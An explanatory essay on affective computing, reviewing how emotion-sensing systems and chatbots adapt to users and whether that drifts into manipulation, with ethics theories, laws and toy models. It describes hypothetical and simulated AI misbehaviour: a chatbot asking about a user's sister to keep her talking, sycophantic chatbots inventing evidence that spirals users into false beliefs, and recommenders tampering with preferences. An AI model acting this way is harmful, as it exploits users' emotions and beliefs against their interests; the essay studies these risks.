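# Emotional synchronisation between people and AI systems, and whether it drifts into manipulation

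## How systems read and respond to emotion

Affective computing is the design of computer systems that detect, interpret, simulate or respond to human emotion. The field began in the 1990s with cameras and skin sensors, and now includes chatbots that answer a sad message with a sympathetic one. Many of these systems read a person's emotion, adapt to it, change the emotion by doing so, and then read it again, a cycle researchers call an affective loop. Researchers build these loops for good reasons, such as teaching, improving road safety and comforting lonely people. The worry is that a system that keeps adjusting to someone's reactions could end up manipulating that person, even though nobody designed it to.

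### Picard's programme

Rosalind Picard, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Laboratory, named the field of affective computing. Her 1995 technical report, *Affective Computing*, described computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". Her 1997 book of the same title narrowed "influences" to "deliberately influences". The earlier wording plainly covers unintended influence, but the later wording may not.

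Picard based her case on neurology. Patients with frontal lobe damage, who had lost some of their ability to feel, spent far too long on decisions that other people make easily. She concluded that emotion is a working part of rational thought, and that a computer that deals with people needs at least to recognise and express emotion. She treated whether a computer should also "have" emotions (the quotation marks are hers) as a separate and more troubling question.

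One of her examples was a computer piano teacher that monitors the pupil's face as well as the playing. If the pupil is interested and doing well, the program moves on to harder exercises. If it detects frustration and many mistakes, it slows down and offers encouragement. Good human teachers do the same, because frustration usually comes before quitting.

A student asked Picard whether the subject was better left alone. She answered that the worst outcome of computers recognising and inducing emotion might be manipulation for malicious purposes, and that cinema, marketing and politics already manipulate emotion for good and bad ends. That answer assumes that someone is manipulating on purpose, but elsewhere in the same report she wrote that computers already influence our emotions, and that the open questions are how deliberately, how directly and to what end.

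*Affective User Interfaces*, a 2025 handbook chapter by Salah and El Ali, surveys uses of emotion-sensing systems, most of which have benign aims. Carmakers install systems that monitor drivers for drowsiness and distraction, and researchers have tried to calm angry drivers with music, soft light or a sympathetic voice. Paro, a robotic seal that responds to touch with sounds and movements, gives older people and people with dementia some of the comfort of a pet without the upkeep. Salah and El Ali caution that drivers may find the help distracting or patronising, and that a robot seal should not replace human company.

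### Once round the loop

Picard also imagined a "digital disc jockey" that would choose music in the car to suit the driver's mood. Researchers at Philips in Eindhoven later built something close to it. Van der Zwaag's doctoral thesis, *Music directs your mood* (2012), provided the experimental basis for a player that picks songs to move a listener towards a chosen mood, and the University of Groningen's *Affective music player is perfect DJ* (2012) describes how the prototype works. A driver who is tense after an hour in traffic, for example, could ask such a player for calm.

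The cycle starts with sensing. A sensor on a wristwatch measures the temperature of the driver's skin and how well it conducts electricity, which depends on how moist it is. Other systems use a camera to follow facial muscles, a microphone to pick up pitch and loudness, a heart-rate monitor, or the words a person types. Janssen, van den Broek and Westerink, who built a similar player (*Tune in to your emotions*, 2011), ruled out cameras and microphones because people listening to music are often not in front of a camera and tend not to talk. They chose skin temperature because it changes slowly, as moods do. An emotion in the strict sense is a short reaction to a particular event, while a mood can last for hours and often has no obvious cause.

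The system then infers a feeling from its measurements. Some systems sort people into categories such as happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. Others place them on two scales, valence (how pleasant the state is) and arousal (how energetic it is). A tense driver scores low on valence and high on arousal. Two numbers are easy to compute with but can blur distinctions between feelings. Salah and El Ali point out that "depressed" and "bored" land on almost the same spot. Van der Zwaag's player uses skin temperature as its measure of valence and skin conductance as its measure of energy.

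The player then chooses a song by predicting how each one will change this driver's body. It bases its first predictions on features such as tempo, or on the driver's own ratings, and later ones on how the driver responded before. If the driver wants calm, the player picks a song that should lower the energy reading.

The song may not have the predicted effect, so the sensor takes a new reading after it plays and the player revises its prediction for that song. If a favourite has stopped working because the driver has heard it too often, its predicted effect shrinks and the player chooses other songs instead. The cycle then repeats. Janssen and colleagues cite evidence that about eight minutes of music, or two to three songs, is enough to shift a mood. Van der Zwaag found that drivers could become calmer by asking the player for the right mood.

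The loop seems harmless largely because the driver set the goal and can tell whether the player is meeting it. The piano teacher is a little different, since its designer decided that it should maximise the pupil's interest and pleasure.

### Running on wrong readings

Inferring emotion is the weakest step, and Janssen and colleagues left it out of their music player because they thought poorly of existing attempts to recognise emotion from the body. Their player targets a bodily state instead. To choose that state, they played 24 people either eight minutes of music that the listeners had chosen as cheering or a sad cello piece. Skin temperature averaged 0.92 standard deviations above each person's own mean during the sad music and 0.21 above it during the happy music. To improve a listener's mood, the player therefore picks songs that cool the skin. They then tested it in everyday conditions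 over several weeks and reported that it could handle the noise.

According to the University of Groningen's account, van der Zwaag's player uses the opposite rule, treating rising skin temperature as a sign that the listener is becoming more positive. Both projects came from the same Philips department at about the same time. The two rules cannot both be right for the same listener in the same situation, and a player using the wrong one would choose songs that made the listener sadder while interpreting its sensor readings as steady improvement.

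Physical activity, mental effort and coffee also change the body's signals. Facial expressions are not much more reliable. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar, in *Normative Issues of Affective Computing*, cite the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her team, who found too little evidence that particular expressions reliably go with particular emotions. People may frown when they are not sad, or be pleased with a product without smiling at it. Habits of expression also differ between cultures. Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Machines*, contrast Japan, where people tend to show emotion subtly and hold back anger, with the more direct style common in Germany. A system trained on expressive faces could easily mistake restrained anger for calm.

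Programs learn to recognise emotion from examples that people have labelled, but nobody can label a feeling directly. According to Salah and El Ali, a trained coder needs 50 to 60 minutes to score one minute of facial video, and those scores record only visible movements. A program with a high accuracy score may therefore be good only at matching observers' labels.

Poor emotion recognition is little protection against bad influence. A feedback loop needs only a signal that changes when the system acts and a rule about which changes to seek, so a system can learn what moves a reading even if its designers don't know what the reading measures. As a partial remedy, Picard suggested in 1995 that a computer that reads emotions should show people what it is reading, so that they can see when it is wrong.

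### What language models changed

Chatbots can detect emotion from text, without a sensor such as a wristband. The large language models behind ChatGPT and similar products learn from vast amounts of human writing, which is full of emotion and other people's responses to it. When someone types "fine, I'll sort it out myself", the model can detect the resentment even though no emotion word appears. Older text tools mostly counted words from lists of positive and negative terms. Models that take spoken input can also use the tone and pace of a voice.

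The way systems respond has changed as well. A music player can choose only among the songs in its library, whereas a chatbot can express sympathy, reassure, tease or flatter in any words, so its reply is itself an emotional signal. A single network both infers the user's emotion and chooses the response, usually without producing a separate emotion reading of the kind Picard wanted displayed. The goal is also vaguer. The driver gave the music player a target, but a chatbot mostly produces the kinds of reply that its training favoured, and that training depends in part on how people reacted to earlier replies.

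Chatbots adapt at several speeds, the fastest being within a conversation. The model processes the conversation so far each time it writes a reply, so a change of mood in the latest message can change the next answer within seconds. The model itself stays the same, and the effect is gone in a new conversation.

If a chatbot has a memory, its adaptation to a user can carry over between conversations and build up over months in a profile specific to that person. Many chatbots store notes about a user or search old conversations, then feed the result back into the model in later conversations. A note might record that the user is going through a divorce and dislikes blunt advice.

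The slowest adaptation changes the model itself, which affects the replies everyone gets. Developers collect people's reactions, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two replies, or simply continuing to talk. They often use these reactions to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people will like a reply. People compare pairs of replies to the same message, and the reward model learns to give each reply a score that fits their choices. In the usual formulation, if reply A has score *a* and reply B has score *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The chatbot then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring kinds of reply become more likely. This process is the core of reinforcement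 learning from human feedback.

The score predicts how much people will approve of a reply. If people tend to prefer replies that make them feel understood, those replies get higher scores and become more common, even though nobody wrote a rule about feelings. Unless the developers add a separate measure, the training does not track whether a reply did the person any good a month later. Training on these scores also affects people who never rated a reply, because they use the same model as those who did.

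### Mirroring, contagion and synchrony

Three things that can happen between a person and a chatbot look much alike in a transcript. In a hypothetical exchange, a woman tells a chatbot that she is furious because her manager mocked her in front of the whole team. The chatbot replies that the manager's behaviour was outrageous. She writes back, angrier, that she will resign tonight.

When a user sends an angry message and the chatbot replies with indignation, the reply mirrors her emotion. Anyone can see this by comparing the two texts. Emotional contagion occurs if the emotion in the reply affects hers, for example by making her angrier. The transcript is not enough to establish this, because she might have grown angrier anyway as she went over the details. A researcher would have to compare people who got an indignant reply with similar people who got a calm one. A calm reply would not mirror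 her anger, but it could still be contagious if it calmed her down.

Emotional synchrony appears only over a longer stretch, when the emotions on the two sides rise and fall together. The chatbot may be following the person, or each may be influencing the other. *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution* describes a view of emotion in which mutual influence is normal. On this view, people in an interaction "directly co-determine each other's emotional state" rather than first working out each other's feelings and then responding. If that holds for chatbots too, mirroring and contagion reinforce each other. With mirroring alone, the chatbot reflects the person's emotion, which stays roughly the same.

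A chatbot's misreading of a user's mood can also affect how the user feels and writes. Suppose a user makes a dark joke, and the chatbot mistakes it for despair and responds with grave concern. The user, a little unsettled, writes more seriously, and that message seems to confirm the chatbot's first reading.

### How common emotional use is

Estimates of the share of adults who bring their feelings to a chatbot range from a tenth to a third, mainly because surveys ask about different things. The lowest figure comes from the narrowest question: in February 2026, one in ten American adults said they used chatbots for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, the share was one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Only about half of adults used chatbots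 (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026), so the overall figure among users is nearer one in five.

Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), based on a survey in May, found that 27% of American adults used AI for "social, emotional and personal purposes", a category that, as Newsday noted, included entertainment and relationship advice. Half of that group, or about 13% of all adults, said they talked through personal problems or feelings with AI, which is close to Pew's figure. In Britain, a survey of 2,000 adults by the government's AI Security Institute found that one in three had used AI for emotional support or social interaction and one in 25 did so daily, according to AI Productivity's *One in Three UK Adults Now Use AI Chatbots for Emotional Support*. Most of them used general-purpose chatbots, and some used voice assistants such as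 Alexa.

Young people seem to be turning to chatbots more often for emotional advice. AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots* reports on surveys by the research institute RAND, which asked American adolescents and young adults whether they went to chatbots for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. About 13% said yes in early 2025 and 19% in the latest survey, taken in November. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a survey of 4,641 people in seven countries, found that people aged 25 to 44, married people and the better-off were among the most likely to use AI this way, so the typical adult user may not be isolated. Socioeconomic status was the strongest single predictor.

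In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 49% of American adults under 30 said chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, while 23% said they do more to help.

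## What counts as manipulation in ethics and law

Every affective loop influences the person in it, but influence is often harmless and sometimes kind. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers someone reasons to weigh, and from coercion, which leaves only one sensible option. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten everyday tactics, including charm, guilt trips and nagging, and notes that people may not agree that all of them are manipulation.

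Two invented cases show where the main accounts differ. Ruth cannot sleep the night before she gets a biopsy result, and at midnight she tells a chatbot she is certain it is cancer. The chatbot answers warmly, suggests that she breathe slowly, and points out that being called in for an appointment doesn't indicate what the result is. She calms down.

Half an hour later, Ruth types that she ought to go to bed. The chatbot replies that it keeps thinking about what she said about her sister, and asks whether they ever made up. Ruth stays for another hour. Training made such questions more common because people tend to answer them, though nobody at the company wrote this one or asked for others like it.

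### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the best-known account in writing about technology. It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. People who find out afterwards typically feel "played".

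Lying is one way to manipulate someone, and tempting them or making them feel guilty while hiding the strategy is another. Nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, may or may not be manipulative. A nutrition label is open and helps people think. A cafeteria that puts salad at eye level plausibly manipulates its customers, though perhaps for a good enough reason.

Susser and colleagues worry about information technology because it can reveal when a person is vulnerable. They cite a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could work out when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this ability to target advertisements.

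The calming reply passes this test easily. Ruth wanted comfort, could see how the chatbot was giving it, and would hardly feel tricked if someone explained the method to her. The question about her sister is harder to judge, because Ruth can see the question but not why it appeared just as she was leaving. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which classifies emotional manipulation by chatbots, treats this kind of concealment as central, in which the system pursues an objective that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. The question looks manipulative by that standard, but probably isn't under Susser and colleagues' definition, because nobody intended it.

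Some manipulation is also quite open, and the philosopher Michael Klenk collects examples in *(Online) Manipulation*. A father who thinks New York is dangerous tells his daughter all weekend that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes, and she cancels her trip. An office worker drinks in front of a rival for promotion who is a recovering alcoholic, openly hoping for a relapse. A marketing expert approaching 30 sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

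Susser and colleagues suspect that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a hidden one. That might explain the father, but not the baby advertisements, which work on someone who understands them completely. Klenk adds that the hidden-influence view makes manipulation depend on the victim's alertness. On that view, if Ruth guessed what the question was for and stayed anyway, she would not be manipulated. He thinks this wrongly steers policy towards educating the public, when the problem lies with whoever is doing the influencing.

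### Influence that bypasses or corrupts reasoning

On another family of views, manipulation is wrong because of what it does to a person's thinking. The simplest version says that manipulation bypasses reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising doing. This definition is too narrow, because a guilt trip is manipulative even though it engages the target's reasoning. A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, which is too broad because it includes dressing up for a job interview and graphic warnings about smoking. Emotional appeals can also be reasonable. Someone who asks "how would you feel if she did that to you?" is offering a moral consideration. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, counting emotion as part of reasoning still leaves the original question of which emotional appeals are manipulative.

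Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it is fixed on something that matters little to the choice at hand. This account explains trickery well but is weaker on nagging and emotional blackmail, which work by pressure. In a theory published in 2025, Noggle tries to cover both by saying that a manipulator induces mistakes, including the mistake of giving in to pressure against one's own better judgement.

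On this view, the calming reply improves Ruth's reasoning. She was certain of something without evidence, and the reply brought her fear closer to the facts. She might have felt just as calm if the chatbot had told her the result was sure to be fine, but her calm would have depended on a belief that nobody could support. Measuring her mood therefore cannot show whether the chatbot manipulated her.

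The question about her sister contains nothing false, but it draws her attention away from sleep, and she stays although she has just said that she ought to go. Noggle's later theory would count the question as manipulative if she stayed against her own judgement, but not if she decided that she would rather talk than lie awake. A log showing that the session ran for another hour would not distinguish the two cases.

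Lydia Farina argues in *From knowing too little to knowing too much* that emotions help people notice what they value, so a system that can steer emotions can interfere with how people check their actions against their values. She accepts that such steering can help, for example when someone at risk of acting on an overwhelming emotion would want to be nudged away from doing so. She also expects the risk of interference to grow as emotion recognition improves, since an accurate system can confirm that its influence worked.

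How much autonomy people lose to manipulation is partly an empirical question. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, distinguishes the claim that manipulation often undermines autonomy from the claim that it always does. The weaker claim allows exceptions, so evidence that a chatbot manipulated people would not by itself show that they had lost control of their decisions.

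### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) defines manipulation as influence that aims at a goal using a method the influencer did not choose in order to reveal reasons to the target. He first called such influence "careless", but dropped the word because it suggested laziness, and many manipulators are meticulous.

A politician who presents arguments only because they win votes is therefore manipulating voters, even if the arguments are sound. A video site that recommends whatever keeps people watching is also manipulating them. It may recommend an excellent documentary, but it would have recommended an extremist rant if that had held the viewer longer.

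Ruth's second case fits this description closely. The chatbot asked about her sister because such questions get answers, regardless of whether she had any reason to stay. The first case is harder for Klenk's view to accommodate. The calming reply gave her a good reason to be less afraid, but it would still count as manipulative under this view if training favoured it only because people rate soothing replies highly.

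Klenk accepts conclusions like this more readily than most people would. He thinks parents often manipulate small children who cannot yet follow reasons, and he suspects that this is often permissible. As he uses it, the word "manipulation" does not in itself imply blame. Shlomo Cohen takes a similar view in his 2025 book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. He argues that soothing someone's insecurities to make a conversation easier can count as manipulation, and that there is usually nothing bad about it.

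The word "manipulation" could then cover almost everything a chatbot does. Klenk acknowledges that it remains a challenge to avoid classifying generative AI as manipulative too broadly. He suggests comparing the method a system used with the one it would have used if it had aimed to reveal reasons. The two replies to Ruth's panic might be nearly identical, but when she tried to go to bed, a reply chosen to help her think would probably have been "good night".

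### Four marks for AI systems

Researchers testing AI systems for manipulation need criteria that are easier to measure than a philosophical definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) proposes four: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Researchers have to investigate each one, and a system can show some without the others.

A system has an incentive to change people's behaviour if its objective rewards it for doing so. A recommender system, for example, can score better by making its users more predictable. A chatbot trained on approval has some incentive to make people feel good, and one trained on session length has an incentive to keep them talking. Training would favour behaviour that serves these incentives, but a system may never have learned how to act on them.

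*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) uses a definition of intent that doesn't require a mind. Under this definition, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective. If a model wrote in its working notes that mentioning the sister would stop Ruth from leaving, that would be strong evidence of such intent. The case would be much weaker if the model had only acquired a habit of asking personal questions.

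Covertness is the degree to which people don't understand what the system is doing to them. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman consider it a good proxy for manipulation, but note that it fails for guilt trips. Harm is the hardest criterion to establish, because it may appear only after months and because a person can be wronged without being harmed. For example, most people would object if a doctor tricked them into a treatment, even one that cured them.

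Consent also complicates all four marks. Someone who downloads an app to stop smoking wants it to change their behaviour, and may be glad if it uses every psychological trick it can. The driver who asks van der Zwaag's music player to calm them has consented in much the same way, but Ruth has given no such consent about her bedtime.

The calming reply involves an incentive but little covertness and no obvious harm. The question about the sister involves an incentive, a partly hidden purpose and a small loss of sleep, and the intent behind it is uncertain. This seems a fair description of both cases, and saying more would require measuring the four marks in each.

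### Manipulation without a manipulator

Whether a system with no intentions can manipulate anyone depends partly on how strictly we use the word. Klenk's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) describes a website that runs automated A/B tests, which show visitors different designs and keep whichever performs best. The designer wants only a "good" site, but the winning page uses a dark pattern, a design feature that steers users towards choices that serve the provider rather than themselves. Many people would call that page manipulative, although nobody intended to manipulate anyone.

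Klenk handles the case by replacing intention with function. A page that makes a subscription hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, because that effect explains why the page is the way it is. Similarly, the question about Ruth's sister has the function of keeping people talking if training made such questions common because they had that effect. It doesn't have that function if the model just copied a habit of friendly conversation from human writing. The words would be identical in either case, so researchers have to look at the training to tell which it was.

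A system can behave manipulatively without being an agent that anyone could sensibly blame, so we should treat manipulation and blame as separate questions. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) asks how we should evaluate influence that arises in an interaction when no identifiable human intention accounts for it. People can still be blamed, because they chose the training signal, decided what to measure and released the product. Carroll and colleagues hold that designers remain responsible even when they did not intend their system to manipulate.

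Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, identifies three components of manipulation: an intention to change a decision, an incentive to do so, and some deniability. He allows that the incentive may come from a different person or system. A chatbot and its maker can split the components if the model produces the behaviour and the company collects the revenue, and each fact makes the other easier to deny.

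Negligence is probably a better model than fraud for this kind of manipulation. A company that trains a model to lengthen sessions without checking how it does so takes a foreseeable risk. The company's position is worse if its own tests show that the model keeps people talking when they try to leave, because continuing is then a deliberate choice. A developer who builds a product on someone else's model may bear less responsibility for the model's trained behaviour, but still chooses the instructions, the memory features and the measures of success.

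### Therapists, friends and teachers

Adapting to someone's emotions is not manipulation in itself, because good human helpers do it all the time. A therapist slows down when a client becomes agitated, a teacher encourages a pupil who is about to give up, and a friend picks the right moment for bad news.

Some human helpers occasionally manipulate people, and their role does not give them a general exemption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a physician who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is unconvinced but takes it to keep on good terms. Another example is a teacher who manipulates a student into a course that later opens up new careers. The student gains autonomy in the long run, but it would still have been better to persuade her. Human helpers can also have bad incentives, for example when a therapist who charges by the hour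 gains from clients who never finish.

The main difference between helping and manipulating is the purpose of the adaptation. A therapist and client usually agree on a goal, such as taking the train again, and the therapist can judge each technique by whether it brings that goal closer. If therapy succeeds, the client eventually leaves. The profession also has supervision, rules and penalties to keep therapists working towards the client's goal. None of this works perfectly, but it gives the therapist reasons to stop doing something the client enjoys if it isn't helping.

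Whether an influence counts as manipulation also depends on how open it is. Farina gives the example of inviting a friend for a morning run after they have said they want to run more and dislike running alone. The invitation plays on friendship, but the friend knows the reason for it and has already endorsed the goal.

Unlike chatbots, friends also get tired, disagree and have troubles of their own. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, quote a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot and remarked that it "will never get tired". They also point out that people's preferences shift during a long relationship with an AI system, which complicates any test based on what the user wants. If Ruth comes to prefer midnight conversations with the chatbot to calling her sister, her satisfaction might show that the chatbot serves her well, or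 that it has changed what she wants.

A chatbot could meet the same standard as a good therapist if its developers let users set the goal, checked whether they were better off a month later, and trained it not to prolong conversations needlessly. A therapist who kept an anxious client coming back for the fees would fail that standard. The comparison with human helpers therefore shows that a chatbot is not manipulative merely because it adapts to emotion, but it does not settle whether a particular product manipulates people.

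### Where the law draws the line

European law comes closest to banning manipulation as such. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that distort behaviour in similarly harmful ways by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

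In principle, European law can cover manipulation that nobody designed. The word "purposefully" in Article 5 of the EU AI Act seems to require intent, but the same provision covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. The Act's preamble adds that nobody need have intended the harm. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on Article 5, published in February 2025, note that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback.

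The requirement of significant harm is the bigger obstacle, and one hour of lost sleep plainly does not meet it. Krook acknowledges that the Act recognises harms that build up over time, but doubts it will prevent them in practice. A chatbot could reinforce someone's low mood over weeks or months through conversations that each seem insignificant, and a regulator would struggle to identify the decision that the technique distorted. The Act also does not list being frightened at midnight as a vulnerability. After a Belgian man's death in 2023, which his widow blamed on a chatbot, academics argued in an open letter that "everyone is vulnerable" to this kind of manipulation.

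Article 5 also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Picard's piano teacher, which watches the pupil's face for frustration, would probably be illegal in a European school, even if it taught well. The ban does not cover systems that detect tired drivers, because the Act does not treat fatigue as an emotion. The Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and heart rates, so it does not apply to a chatbot that detects resentment in a typed message, even in a classroom.

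American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a companion chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed that clause, which came closest to covering Ruth's second case.

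Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that the California law should unambiguously cover general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, because emotional support often begins while someone is getting help with an email or preparing for a doctor's appointment. They also object that the law addresses isolated interactions, when the harm they fear is a gradual change in whom people turn to for support.

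New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires AI companions to have a procedure for handling signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They must also notify users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. The law's definition of an AI companion includes systems that remember earlier conversations and ask unprompted questions about emotions. The question about Ruth's sister closely fits that description, but the law uses the feature only to decide which products it covers and allows the question itself.

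China's internet regulator addressed dependence more directly in draft rules on human-like interactive services, published in December 2025. The draft prohibited providers from designing services to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave the conversation. Providers also had to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and to intervene when either became extreme. This last requirement may change in the final rules, but it presents regulators with an awkward choice, because a system can detect emotional dependence (a felt need for the system, with distress when it is unavailable) only by monitoring feelings that it could also exploit.

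### Why disclosure may not be enough

The most common legal remedy is to tell people that they are talking to an AI. This helps users who believe they are talking to a person, but many users already know they aren't and respond emotionally anyway. ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist. Kirk and colleagues recount that its creator's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room so she could continue in private. They argue that people can bond with a system without mistaking it for a human, as long as it gives social cues and seems to be the source of what it says.

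Krook says there is growing evidence that labelling a system as AI deepens users' trust in it. If so, regularly reminding users that a chatbot is AI could make it seem more honest without changing its behaviour.

More importantly, the label only states that Ruth is talking to a machine, which she already knows. She doesn't know that training favoured questions that keep people talking. A notice explaining this would be more useful, but understanding an influence does not always stop it from working, as the marketing expert who saw through the baby advertisements shows. Shi and colleagues would warn new users that regular use may change whom they turn to for support, and tell them when a conversation shifts from a task to emotional support. They also propose separating emotional support from measures of engagement, such as time spent, messages sent and return visits. That would change what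 the system gains from Ruth's attention, even if she never read the notice.

### Questions for the evidence

The accounts disagree about intent and covertness, but the facts that would settle most real cases are much the same for all of them:

1. Do chatbots follow their users' emotions, and do the emotions they express change how users feel?
2. Does training on people's reactions produce behaviour that wins approval or longer use at the user's expense, without anyone asking for it?
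3. Do people end up worse off after weeks or months, and does the provider gain from the same behaviour that harms them?
4. Do users understand what the system is doing, and would they still accept it if they did?
5. What did the company know, and what did it change once it knew?

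## Why repeated adaptation could drift: theory and simple models

Nobody at the company behind Ruth's chatbot wrote the question about her sister, so if the question was manipulative, something other than a person's plan has to explain it. One candidate is drift, a gradual change towards manipulation that arises from repeated adaptation and that nobody chose. Drift needs four links to hold together:

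1. The system tracks the user's emotion, so its replies change when the user's mood does.
2. The emotion in its replies changes how the user feels.
3. Users' reactions help decide which behaviour the system keeps.
4. The behaviour that earns good reactions is sometimes not the behaviour that is good for the user.

A chatbot can track and influence a user's emotions in a loop within a single conversation. Learning from users' reactions happens more slowly, through training and the company's product decisions. If any of these steps were missing, a chatbot could still manipulate people in other ways, but it would not have drifted into manipulation by adapting to their emotions.

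### A toy model of one conversation

Let *u* measure how upset a user is, where 0 means calm. The emotion in the chatbot's reply is *c* = *k*·*u*, where *k* is the strength of its mirroring. If *k* is 1, the reply expresses as much distress as the user feels. If *k* is 0, the reply is neutral, and if *k* is negative, it expresses the opposite feeling, such as calm in answer to anger.

The user's next emotion is *a*·*u* + *b*·*c*, where *a* is the share of the feeling that would last until the next message regardless of the reply, and *b* is how strongly the reply's emotion affects the user. Since *c* is *k*·*u*, each turn multiplies the feeling by *a* + *b*·*k*. The table uses invented values, *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3.

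| Mirroring (*k*) | Each turn multiplies the feeling by | Feeling after ten turns, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 2.6 |

The feeling grows if *a* + *b*·*k* is more than 1, which happens when *k* exceeds (1 − *a*)/*b*, or about 0.67 with these numbers. Weaker mirroring still slows recovery: the feeling halves in about three turns with a neutral chatbot, but takes between six and seven with *k* at 0.33. If something outside the conversation also adds one unit of upset every turn, the feeling settles at 5 with the neutral chatbot and at 10 with *k* at 0.33.

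Real feelings do not grow without limit, and *a* and *b* surely differ between people and from day to day. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) estimates a slope much like *k* from conversations with companion chatbots, but we cannot tell from *k* alone whether a loop is growing. A degree of mirroring that is harmless for someone who calms down quickly could be bad for someone who broods.

Amplification is also not in itself manipulation. The same equation describes a user who has just got a new job and becomes happier as the chatbot shares the excitement. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of people in intimate relationships with chatbots, found that the loop pushed people further in whatever direction they were already going. It helped most clearly when people had come to recover emotionally, and it did harm when they were avoiding the friction of human relationships. It also mattered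 whether people could notice the effects and step back, and whether they had other users to talk to.

### Spiralling without a goal

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a similar loop in beliefs. The simulated user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks a true piece at random. A sycophantic one picks or invents the piece that best supports the opinion she just stated. It has no goal of convincing her of either claim. The user revises her belief exactly as probability theory prescribes, except that she wrongly assumes the chatbot is impartial.

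The user almost never became 99% confident of the false claim when the chatbot was impartial, but did so in half of the simulated conversations when every reply was sycophantic. Even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the rate measurably.

The researchers then tried a chatbot that invented evidence at random, so its replies no longer depended on what the user said. She still went wrong sometimes, but less often than with the sycophantic chatbot. This is good evidence that the feedback itself caused some of her errors. But in this model the chatbot is the user's only source of evidence, whereas a real person can ask a friend or look something up.

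### Systems that change their own users

The chatbots in these two models don't learn. A system that learns from its users' reactions can score better either by serving the users more successfully or by changing them.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for cases where an algorithm's own behaviour changes the inputs it later receives. A news site that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning what its readers like, but also if its recommendations make readers' tastes more predictable or drive away readers who are hard to predict. Such shifts are not always bad. A collision alarm, for example, is meant to prevent the crashes it warns about.

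Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, offer a test for whether a system exploits its ability to change its users' preferences. The test needs no evidence about intentions, because it compares the system with a version trained in a world where recommendations have no effect on what users later want. If the two would recommend different things in the same situation, the real system is exploiting that effect, which they call user tampering.

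They also built a simulation in which tampering could earn the recommender more clicks. The recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and scores a point for each click. A "strong left" user at first clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the rest. Articles from the opposing side make partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles later, a rule loosely based on research into social media. The recommender isn't given this rule and learns by trial and error which sequences of articles earn the most clicks.

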